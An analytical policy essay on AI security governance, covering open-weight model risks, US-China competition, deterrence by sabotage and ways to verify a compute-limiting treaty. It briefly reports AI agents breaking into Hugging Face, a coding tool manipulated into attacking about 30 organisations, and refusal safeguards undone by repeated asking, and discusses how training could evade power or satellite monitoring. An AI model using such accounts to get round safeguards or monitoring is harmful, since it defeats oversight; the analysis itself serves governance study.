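Some of the best evidence that AI helps defenders comes from restricted access. Anthropic let Firefox's engineers use an early version of Mythos Preview, which it had not released to the public, and they found 271 vulnerabilities and fixed them in one release. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, said that defenders "finally have a chance to win" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This supports Zuckerberg's proposal for early checkpoints much better than it supports wide release. It also shows a limit of that proposal, because the engineers who could fix Firefox were Firefox's own, and early access for the US government doesn't extend to most software companies or to hospitals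 in other countries.

### How far open models trail, and whether their safeguards last

Closed models are usually ahead of open ones, so defenders already get something of a head start. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute measured this lead for hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 computers, which the institute thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

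Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May that open models trailed closed ones by four months on average across all abilities. In October it put the gap in hacking at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. Epoch and the British testers use different tests, so the October estimate doesn't show that the gap has widened since July. The British figures probably overstate the closed models' lead slightly, because the testers made no special effort to get the most out of the open ones.

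Defenders would have the four-month lead in the last row of the table if they got the closed model on the day of its release and started patching at once, but most don't. The gap also varies by skill. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Zhipu's own figures, in which GLM-5.3 found flaws slightly more often than Anthropic's Mythos 5 (84.5 percent against 83.8) but scored much lower at building exploits (54.4 against 78.0). If those figures hold up, they are fairly good news for defenders, who need to find flaws but rarely need to exploit them.

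Once a developer publishes the weights, the remaining safeguard is mostly refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The British testers say that anyone with the weights can often reverse it easily. In their tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after they asked again a few times. The Decoder reports that in a joint test by British and American government institutes, the safeguards of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 blocked no offensive hacking work. These tests show that the safeguards were weak to begin with, not that users removed strong ones. Researchers are working on more durable methods, but Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* says that even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they adapt it.

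Real criminals have not made full use of any of this. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that attackers could download GLM-5.2 and build their own hacking tools instead of buying them from other criminals. But it quoted an expert who said that many of the AI-made exploits and malware in circulation weren't very good, because criminals lacked the skill to use the models well. GLM-5.3 has come out since then, and better models take less skill to use.

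### Biological weapons

David Wroe writes in Open Forum that Zuckerberg "exempted biological threats" from his strategy, and that a strategy that needs an exemption for the most dangerous case can't be very reliable for the others. Zuckerberg's essay doesn't support the claim that he made an exemption. He names bioterrorism alongside cyberattack when he says that defenders must always have more power and resources. He also writes that biological and chemical risk calls for "additional humility", because there are few precedents to show how likely an attack is. Wroe may have had other wording in mind, since he was responding to a week of publicity that included a newspaper article by Zuckerberg.

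Wroe has a point, though. Zuckerberg proposes two measures against biological weapons, control of materials and faster medicine, and neither relies on people with AI checking other people with AI. An exemption might even have made his position easier to defend, since he could have supported strict limits on AI's biological abilities alone.

As evidence, Zuckerberg says that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done much damage with them, perhaps because there is no money in it. If the reason is that few people wanted to, better AI changes little. But if few people had the skill, AI could supply it, and past harm would be a poor predictor of future risk. Synthesising a poison is also a different problem from making a virus that spreads by itself.

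In a statement that Anthropic published in July, Amodei worries that capable models might be able to turn pandemic viruses into weapons quickly and with widely available materials, while defending against them would take years even in the best case. He compares the defensive effort to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into production. If he is right about the materials, controlling them won't work either. He wants tests to settle whether this worry is justified.

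Copying a software fix costs almost nothing, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to people. A disease whose cases doubled every week would go from 100 cases to more than 6 billion in 26 weeks if nothing slowed it. People would change their behaviour long before that, so this is an upper bound, not a forecast, but it shows why a defence that takes years could come too late.

The weakest part of Zuckerberg's answer is his plan to adjust the strategy if harmful examples begin to appear. This is reasonable for harms that start small, but in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, Casey Newton objects that Zuckerberg never explains what would happen with a harm "we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic. Open weights make the objection stronger, because a developer can change its next model but can't withdraw one it has already released. Measurements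 of how far open-weight models lag also help little here, because the British institute warns against drawing conclusions from its hacking tests about other abilities.

### The case for openness

The best example on Zuckerberg's side is Hugging Face. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. The agents still got into Hugging Face's servers, and the company has far more AI expertise than most victims would have. But the case shows that a weaker, downloadable model can help a defender against attackers with a stronger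 one.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya also argues that the incident counts against keeping AI inside a few companies, since it didn't involve open weights. The models that attacked belonged to a closed developer with a lot of safety staff. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks closed models are safe by default, but a developer that keeps the weights can at least withdraw a model after an accident.

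Zuckerberg's deeper worry is who ends up in control. He told Axios that centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks that other people talk about. Many companies share at least part of this concern. In Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of July 24, the signatories argue that relying on a handful of closed models creates single points of failure that can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They concede that developers lose control of weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace.

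Wroe replies that the alternative to open distribution is regulation by elected governments, and that nobody is proposing to give governments unlimited access while cutting off everyone else. This is mostly right, but someone still has to decide which hospitals, companies and countries count as trusted defenders, and that gives them power too.

Open weights may not spread power as far as Zuckerberg hopes. People who download a model still have to pay for the compute to run it, and Meta plans to sell extra compute through an auction. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agrees that open models are important for protection against AI hacking, but he says only Meta would benefit if everybody used its systems, even fully open ones (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

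### Meta and Anthropic on open weights

The companies had to take sides in July, after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that came close to the best American models. Some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Meta, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the open letter against restrictions, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined. OpenAI's signature is a little surprising, because two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. But the letter only calls for avoiding "premature restrictions", so a company could sign it and still want some restrictions later.

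Amodei replied on July 27 that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He thinks a ban on American companies using these models would do nothing about misuse, because terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access and give customers more control, but disagrees that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

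| | Meta (August) | Anthropic (July) |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on open weights | Against | Against |
| Who gains from wide access | Defenders, over time | Possibly attackers, especially in biology |
| Checks before release | Meta's board approves its safety criteria; the US government gets early checkpoints | Mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed |
| Distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) | Protect it | Stop it at industrial scale |
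| What China would have to do | Nothing | Accept the same tests |

Each position suits the company that holds it and requires it to give up little, though that doesn't make either argument wrong. Meta publishes weights and would benefit from learning from its rivals' models. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and The Next Web notes that the White House has accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling one of them. Mandatory tests would also be a relatively small burden for Anthropic, which already tests its models, while a developer of open weights would have to show that a model stays safe after others have modified it.

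Amodei wants tests to decide whether open models carry more risk, which leaves room for an answer he might not like. He also mentions research on making them safer. The Centre for Future Generations proposed something similar in 2025, with developers releasing weights in stages as they demonstrate safety. Zuckerberg's proposal has no test that could count against releasing a model's weights, apart from the criteria that Meta's own board approves.

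Amodei writes that the tests would have to be global to be effective, which means that the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation is possible because preventing AI-designed biological weapons is in China's interest too. Rules that bound only American developers would have missed the two strongest open models of the summer and autumn, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which are both Chinese. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it. Zhipu chose the partners and the length of the delay. In the first version of the patching model, a two-week delay reduces exposure from 95 percent to 69 percent if the partners find the flaws and the owners start patching on the first day.

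## A coalition of democracies and deterrence between states

Amodei's July call for global safety tests is in some tension with the plan he published a month earlier, which starts with a group of democracies and brings in other countries later.

### The coalition in Amodei's June essay

Amodei expects AI to amount soon to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and to become the main source of military and economic power. He writes that a nation three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He also fears that AI could make repression permanent, because automated weapons obey orders that trained people might refuse. For both reasons he wants democracies to stay ahead. Members of his coalition would:

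- share chips and chipmaking machines with one another and deny both to adversaries
- adopt compatible safety rules for AI
- share its economic benefits, for instance by aligning how they approve new medicines
- defend one another with AI-run cyber defences, drones and pooled intelligence
- refuse to use AI for repression at home
- coordinate economic policy if AI puts many people out of work.

Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would begin with countries that are already close politically and offer its benefits to others that meet its standards. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join. If it doesn't, he wants the coalition to be strong enough to "contain and outcompete" the regimes that stay outside.

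The coalition would restrain hostile states by keeping them short of compute and by being better armed. It would rely on members' own rules and police to restrain terrorists. Regulators in each country would require tests for four dangers (cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research) and could block a model that failed. Police and intelligence agencies would work together to track people trying to build weapons with AI. The framework that Anthropic published alongside Dario Amodei's essay covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

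Common rules would end "safety arbitrage" inside the coalition, but a terrorist could still download a Chinese model. Denying China chips might delay the next such model but would not affect access to those already released.

A treaty with China would bind both governments to the same limits and let each check the other's compliance. The coalition asks nothing of China until it wants to join, and then asks it to give up AI-powered repression, a large demand on a one-party state. Arms treaties have usually required much less. In 1972, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences without either having to change how it governed.

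### The lead that Anthropic wants

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, describes how far ahead the company wants democracies to be. In the future it favors, the United States tightens its controls and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's by 2028. In the other, the United States does not tighten them, and Chinese developers are only a few months behind. Anthropic put the American lead in May at several months or more.

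The company gives three reasons why the lead is so short. Smugglers bring chips into China, and prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Chinese developers train models in data centres in Southeast Asia, because American law restricts the sale of chips but not their remote use. They also copy American models by distillation. Anthropic wants Washington to close the first two routes, punish distillation and promote American AI abroad.

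The Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece in America's AI Export Control* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75 percent and the Chinese share at 15 percent, a ratio of five to one. If the compute behind the best models tripled every year, that ratio would give the United States a lead of roughly 18 months. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would raise the ratio to about eleven to one, which would extend the lead to about 26 months.

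By this arithmetic, the United States should already have the lead Anthropic wants, but it doesn't. Part of the reason may be that American compute is divided among several companies and much of it is used to serve customers. Copying is probably another part. If copying is the main reason, tighter chip controls will achieve less than Anthropic hopes, although the company points out that distillation also takes substantial compute.

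Anthropic has applied part of this policy to its own sales. In September 2025 it stopped selling to companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by firms based in China or other restricted regions. Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that December that Chinese companies were using foreign subsidiaries to get around the existing ban, and that Chinese law can force them to share data with the state (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). Anthropic also didn't want to help Chinese AI products win customers abroad.

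Chhabra said that, to the company's knowledge, no other frontier developer had gone as far. That would put the ban at the highest level of support defined in the first section, since Anthropic gave up sales that its rivals could still make. But he didn't say how much revenue Anthropic lost, and the ban may also protect its models from distillation. He asked Congress to consider similar limits for the whole industry, which would remove Anthropic's disadvantage. The ban also supports a coalition against China, so it is weak evidence about whether Anthropic would accept a treaty with China.

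Chhabra's testimony includes a case that shows the limits of denial. A group that Anthropic believes worked for the Chinese state manipulated the company's coding tool into attacking about 30 organisations, and the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Chip controls could not have prevented this, because the model ran on somebody else's chips. A ban on Chinese-owned companies would also not stop spies who hide who they are.

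The coalition also has a problem with its likely first members, America's allies. Amodei calls the MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, a good first step. According to the Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), the bill would give allies 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking tools or face similar restrictions themselves. That is hard to reconcile with a group in which every country keeps full authority over its own affairs. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, writes that allies resent being told to give up Chinese revenue while American firms may still sell some AI chips in China. A House committee approved the bill in April. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, said it was likely to go into the Senate's annual defence bill.

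### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang doubt that China would tolerate a large American lead. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI before moving to Meta a few months later. They argue that a state racing to superintelligence threatens its rivals because it could dominate them if it keeps control of the AI and would endanger everyone if it loses control. They therefore expect rivals to sabotage the project before it is finished, which gives a state that foresees this little reason to start. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

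They set out an example of how a state might escalate:

1. Spying on a developer's messages, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as stealing a model's weights, quietly spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, and deleting code.
4. Physical attacks on data centres or power plants.
5. Wider hostilities, such as attacks on many data centres or threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

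They think defending against this is impractical. Nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and saboteurs could still get in.

For deterrence to work, states must be able to tell rivals' dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. Each must know that the other is ready to attack and understand each step of escalation, so that neither mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. States also need cyberattacks good enough to make missiles unnecessary, and they should build data centres far from cities.

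A small example shows how reliable the threat of sabotage has to be. Suppose a state gains 10 from a successful bid for dominance and loses 5 from a sabotaged one. If s is the chance of successful sabotage, the state gains 10(1 − s) − 5s on average, so the threat deters it only if s is above two thirds. The rival has to notice the project, dare to attack it and succeed. With an 80 percent chance at each step, s is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent, and the state still gains on average. If the three chances are equal, each has to be above about 87 percent for the threat to work.

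Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect threats to restrain terrorists, who are less predictable than states. They propose limiting terrorists' access to AI, as governments already do with nuclear material. Governments would license every sale of advanced chips and track the chips, while developers would guard their models' weights and block harmful requests. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI is often better suited to attack than defence, while Wang's present employer, Zuckerberg, believes the opposite. They also argue that all states, including rivals, have an interest in keeping these tools from terrorists. That makes terrorism a more promising subject for an agreement with China than the AI race itself.

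### Objections to deterrence

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) raises several difficulties that apply here. It is a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, most of them about the AI race in general. Karl Mueller points out that victims may not be able to trace cyberattacks, sabotage or assassinations, so threats to retaliate are hard to make credible. A state that can hide its sabotage might therefore attack harmless projects too. Hendrycks and colleagues count it as an advantage that training runs often go wrong unpredictably, which gives an attacker cover, but a developer that blames a bug for its failed run learns nothing about its rival's resolve and will try again.

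Mueller also stresses that leaders act on their beliefs about a rival's AI, and those beliefs may be wrong. Even OpenAI's staff saw no need to act on a warning sign before the July attack on Hugging Face. A foreign intelligence agency working from stolen messages would probably find it even harder to judge which projects are dangerous.

James Fearon questions how dangerous it is to fall behind in AI. He argues that even very advanced AI could not reliably destroy a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike, since nobody can rehearse such an attack and the defender can use decoys or move its weapons. A nuclear-armed country that trails in AI would then still be safe from invasion and would have less reason to bomb data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI might one day locate submarines and mobile launchers. Neither side can test its claim, but a government could act as if its deterrent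 were at risk without being sure of it. If Fearon is right, Amodei's coalition is less urgent, and the main danger is that small groups could obtain weapons of mass destruction, as Fearon emphasises.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that military and civilian AI often look the same, so checking for military AI would mean intruding on both state and business secrets. They suggest an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, with standards such as watermarks or separate hardware that make military systems recognisable. They think companies would join to win government contracts and keep access to valuable markets. The plan may be more realistic than most because it doesn't depend on companies sacrificing anything.

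Hendrycks and colleagues answer some of these points in advance. They suggest formal understandings that nobody will bury data centres, agreed escalation steps, and inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site complies. These measures would help, but they would also make deterrence much more like the negotiated agreement it was supposed to make unnecessary, and the inspections would need much the same technology as verifying a treaty.

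### What companies say about chips for China

The coalition depends on export controls, and the companies' views on those are easier to compare. The United States has required licences to sell advanced AI chips to China since 2022. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers and would pay 25 percent of the proceeds to the government. Mint's *Anthropic CEO slams US nod for Nvidia AI chip export to China* reports that the rule that followed caps China's purchases at half of what American customers buy.

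| Company | Position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | For tighter controls | Chinese rivals get fewer chips |
| Meta | For chip controls, against curbs on Chinese models | Chinese rivals get fewer chips, and open models stay legal |
| Nvidia | For licensed sales to China | Sells the chips |
| Google | Condemns distillation | Sells closed models and designs AI chips |
| OpenAI | Condemns distillation | Sells closed models |

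At Davos in January, Amodei compared the H200 decision to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Chips are scarce, so fewer sales to China should also leave more for American developers like his. But he takes some risk in saying this, because Nvidia supplies chips that run Anthropic's models. Storyboard18's *Anthropic CEO criticises Nvidia and US administration at Davos* notes that Nvidia had also announced plans two months earlier to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

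Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told two House committees on December 1 that restricting American suppliers would give its Chinese competitor Huawei a protected home market. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that H200 shipments to Chinese customers made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 26, partly because of restrictions on the Chinese side. Current sales are too small to explain Nvidia's concern, but the possible market, which Huang valued at $50 billion in 2025, can explain it. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the White House to remove or soften the China chip provisions in the defence bill.

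Huang's argument could still be right. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, similarly argues that controlled sales discourage Chinese firms from developing competing chips. Anthropic replies that China invested heavily in its chip industry for years before the controls and still can't make enough advanced chips. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

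Zuckerberg warned against curbs on Chinese AI models in July, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta's Zuckerberg Warns Against Curbs on Chinese AI Models*, but supported chip controls in his August essay. Both positions suit a company that buys chips and publishes open models. OpenAI and Google have condemned distillation, which threatens their products, but neither has campaigned for chip controls the way Anthropic has. Google's interest in the controls is mixed because they limit a possible market for its chips while holding back its Chinese competitors. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* attributes 18 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025 to Google's chips, against 67 percent for Nvidia's.

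The pattern also holds for firms that don't build AI models. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026), which opposes export controls, cites a Reuters report that the American memory-chip maker Micron was a driving force behind the MATCH Act. None of these companies has taken the position that would cost it most, so their views on the controls reveal very little about what they would give up for an international agreement.

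### The security dilemma

The main objection to the coalition is the security dilemma, in which steps one side takes to defend itself look like aggression to the other. Amodei presents the chip ban and the mutual defence pact as protection against authoritarian governments. Chinese leaders could reasonably see this as the work of an armed alliance that cuts off their supplies and says it wants to contain them. The Decoder calls the plan "Cold War logic in AI clothing". China can also retaliate. It has already restricted exports of many critical minerals, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*.

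The coalition also treats repression at home and aggression abroad as nearly the same problem. A government can oppress its own people without planning to attack anyone, and surrounding it with a hostile alliance may give it a reason to arm.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, compare the AI contest between the two countries to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who is half a mile from the finish when the opponent is ten miles away should probably run, but if both are at the starting line, they should agree to cancel the race. Goldstein and Salib conclude that the closer China gets to catching up, the less sense it makes for America to race.

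They accept that an AI lead may grow by itself, so each further step ahead is worth more than the last. But they argue that this favours racing only for a country already well ahead, since two equal rivals can match each other's spending and gain almost nothing. They propose a joint laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive, equal control and equal profits, so that both countries get the most powerful AI at the same time. Each country would have to be confident that the other was not hiding a better system. Their precedent is New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, though they acknowledge that its inspections broke down after the invasion of Ukraine.

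The same reasoning can support the coalition. Suppose that winning is worth 50, losing is worth −100 and cancelling the race is worth 0. With even chances, racing is worth −25 on average to each country. If export controls raised America's chance of winning to 90 percent, racing would be worth 35 to America and −85 to China. China would then have a strong reason to want the race stopped. Anthropic expects China to negotiate, and writes that the prospects for productive talks are best when the United States has a large advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to turn to sabotage. America might also reject an offer to stop, because it would give up an expected 35 and get 0.

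Anthropic's better argument is that a close race would harm safety, because it would push companies in both countries to release models without proper testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader with a close rival cuts corners on safety, supports this. Anthropic also reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025, so a Chinese lead might well be less safe than an American one.

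History gives some reason to doubt that a lead makes negotiation easier. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it. The two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defences in 1972, when they were roughly equal. A single technology is weak evidence, and Anthropic could reply that the coalition, unlike the Baruch Plan, offers outsiders chips and medicine as well as rules.

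A lead also makes AI safer only if the leading country uses the extra time for safety. In September Amodei asked the industry to do so by slowing down. The June essay does not commit the coalition to this, so Beijing would have to trust that a country two years ahead would spend those years on safety rather than on extending its lead to three.

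## How compliance with an international AI agreement could be verified

China would have less need to trust American companies if it could check that they had slowed down, and the United States would want to check on Chinese companies too. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that either government could do this by the usual methods. They place AI in an arms-control "dead zone" because military and civilian systems are so hard to tell apart. Nuclear weapons are easier to check because they depend on recognisable plants with few other uses.

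Proposals for an AI agreement mostly avoid the need to verify developers' intentions by limiting how much computing they use to train a model. Training frontier models also requires large, recognisable buildings.

### A draft agreement between the United States and China

The governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, has written a complete agreement with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The agreement is meant to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, which goes far beyond the pacing that Amodei proposes. But a milder treaty could use most of the same mechanisms with higher limits.

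The draft limits training by the number of operations it takes:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Above 10^23 FLOP, nobody may do further training on a model that existed before the agreement.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only methods from an approved list.
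- Below 10^22 FLOP, nobody needs permission.

Many existing models exceed the draft agreement's top limit on training compute. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train V3, and Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, because the draft mainly restricts training.

To enforce the limits, governments would gather AI chips where inspectors can see them. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Each government would have 120 days to register these clusters and would update the register every 90 days. It would give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and factories that they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.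 The draft also bans research into more efficient training and better AI chips, because such advances would make the limits on computing less effective over time.

Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China run the agreement through a council in which each has a veto. A member that suspected a hidden data centre could ask for a challenge inspection, an idea taken from the chemical weapons treaty, and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so either government could block an inspection of its own site. To compensate, the proposal lets both governments do their own intelligence work and gives them everything the agreement's technical staff collects. A veto would also look suspicious, which may help.

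A violator would face closer monitoring, loss of hardware or sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb data centres, including those of countries that never joined. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to do much the same without a treaty, but here members would promise in advance not to retaliate. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or destroy its large clusters. Scher and colleagues admit that this would be hard to enforce, since North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and accepted the resulting sanctions. They wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to sign.

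### How conspicuous a training run is

How easily someone could break these limits in secret depends on how much hardware a forbidden run needs. An H100 can in theory do 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Real training is slower, so suppose each chip does 400 trillion, about 40 percent of the maximum. At that rate, 1,000 chips would finish a run of 10^24 operations (FLOP) in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

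The table compares this run with an example of a large frontier run, which uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It assumes each chip needs about one kilowatt, including cooling.

| H100 chips | Power | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 kW | 5 years | about 2,500 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 145 days |

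Training the larger model within a year takes tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which is hard to hide. The smaller run needs a megawatt for a month, which many ordinary industrial buildings could supply. Scher and colleagues assume less precise arithmetic, which gives about 10^15 operations a second per chip, so they estimate that 16 chips would reach the 10^24 limit in two years instead of five.

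The computing needed to reach a given level of ability also falls over time, by a factor of three each year according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. The larger run uses 500 times as much computing as the smaller one, so at that rate a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce an equally capable model after about 5.7 years, or about 3.5 years if efficiency improved sixfold each year.

Some methods, such as satellite detection, would fail much sooner. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A 145-day training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 10,000 if training became ten times more efficient. Reaching that efficiency would take 2.1 years if efficiency tripled every year, or 1.3 years if it increased sixfold every year.

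The trend might slow under an agreement, since developers find many improvements by running large experiments, but a single discovery could also cause a jump. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven on its own. They therefore want to ban research into such improvements, but the ban may be the hardest part of their draft to verify. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview and track. But a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

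### Finding the chips

A chip register is easiest to keep for chips that haven't been made yet. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore count nearly all new AI chips.

Existing chips are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but it located the buildings for only 15 percent of the total. It looked only at large sites and used public sources, so governments with access to sales records could do much better. But even a register that was 99 percent complete would miss about 200,000 chips, enough for two of the larger runs in the table at the same time. Scher and colleagues think smugglers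 have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China alone.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that they focus more on controlling facilities that inspectors already know about than on finding hidden ones. As the computing needed for a violation shrinks, however, finding hidden facilities is the first task to become impossible. If governments track all new chips, they have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. AI chips usually last only a few years, so a secret stock would lose much of its value unless its owner could replace it.

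Location checks can show whether registered chips are still where they should be. A trusted server sends a chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 4 milliseconds can't be more than 600 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate this method as highly effective and not invasive. They think the American government could introduce it in about a year, using security features that the chips already have. The method can't track chips in transit or in a warehouse, and it doesn't show what a chip is computing. Shipping documents are easier to check but easier to forge, so Avellar and Grunewald give them a low rating.

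Declared data centres are fairly easy to confirm from outside. Large ones have substations, cooling equipment and a heat signature that satellites can see, and governments could share electricity records because they are less sensitive than most intelligence. Intelligence agencies could start using these methods now. But an aluminium smelter uses as much power as a data centre, so telling them apart may require a visit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises against putting AI data centres on sensitive military sites, where visits would be much harder to arrange.

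### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors at a declared data centre still need to tell forbidden training from permitted work, such as answering customers' questions. Training needs much faster connections between chips than answering questions does, so the simplest method is to fit slow cables that make large-scale training impractical. This would suit a site that only serves customers, but a treaty that allows some training would need a more precise method.

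Power use can help reveal AI training. In most large training runs, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, exchange results and start again, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) cites a test by Gargiulo and Kulp in which a sensor on a chip's power cable could tell training from other work with 97 percent accuracy, though some ways of disguising the training still worked. The paper then models a whole data centre with a single meter outside the operator's control. Such a meter can detect training that has this rhythm, and hiding from it takes a lot of resources. But other work with a similar rhythm also sets it off, and training without that rhythm could presumably escape detection. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) extends this research to checking whether a chip's power use fits the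 job its owner has declared.

Network taps are devices on the cables between computers that record the data passing through. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a design, so far only a schematic, that would capture a cluster's traffic so that both sides could check it later. The taps would provide evidence of what the computers did, but someone would still have to determine whether it was allowed.

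Chips could also record their own work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this could eventually give inspectors the clearest view, but that it is also the hardest method to trust. A Chinese inspector would have to believe that an American chip had no hidden functions, and the chip's owner could try to tamper with it. Some chips already have suitable security features, but others might need replacing. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that ideal versions would take two to five years to develop, and knew of no significant progress a year later.

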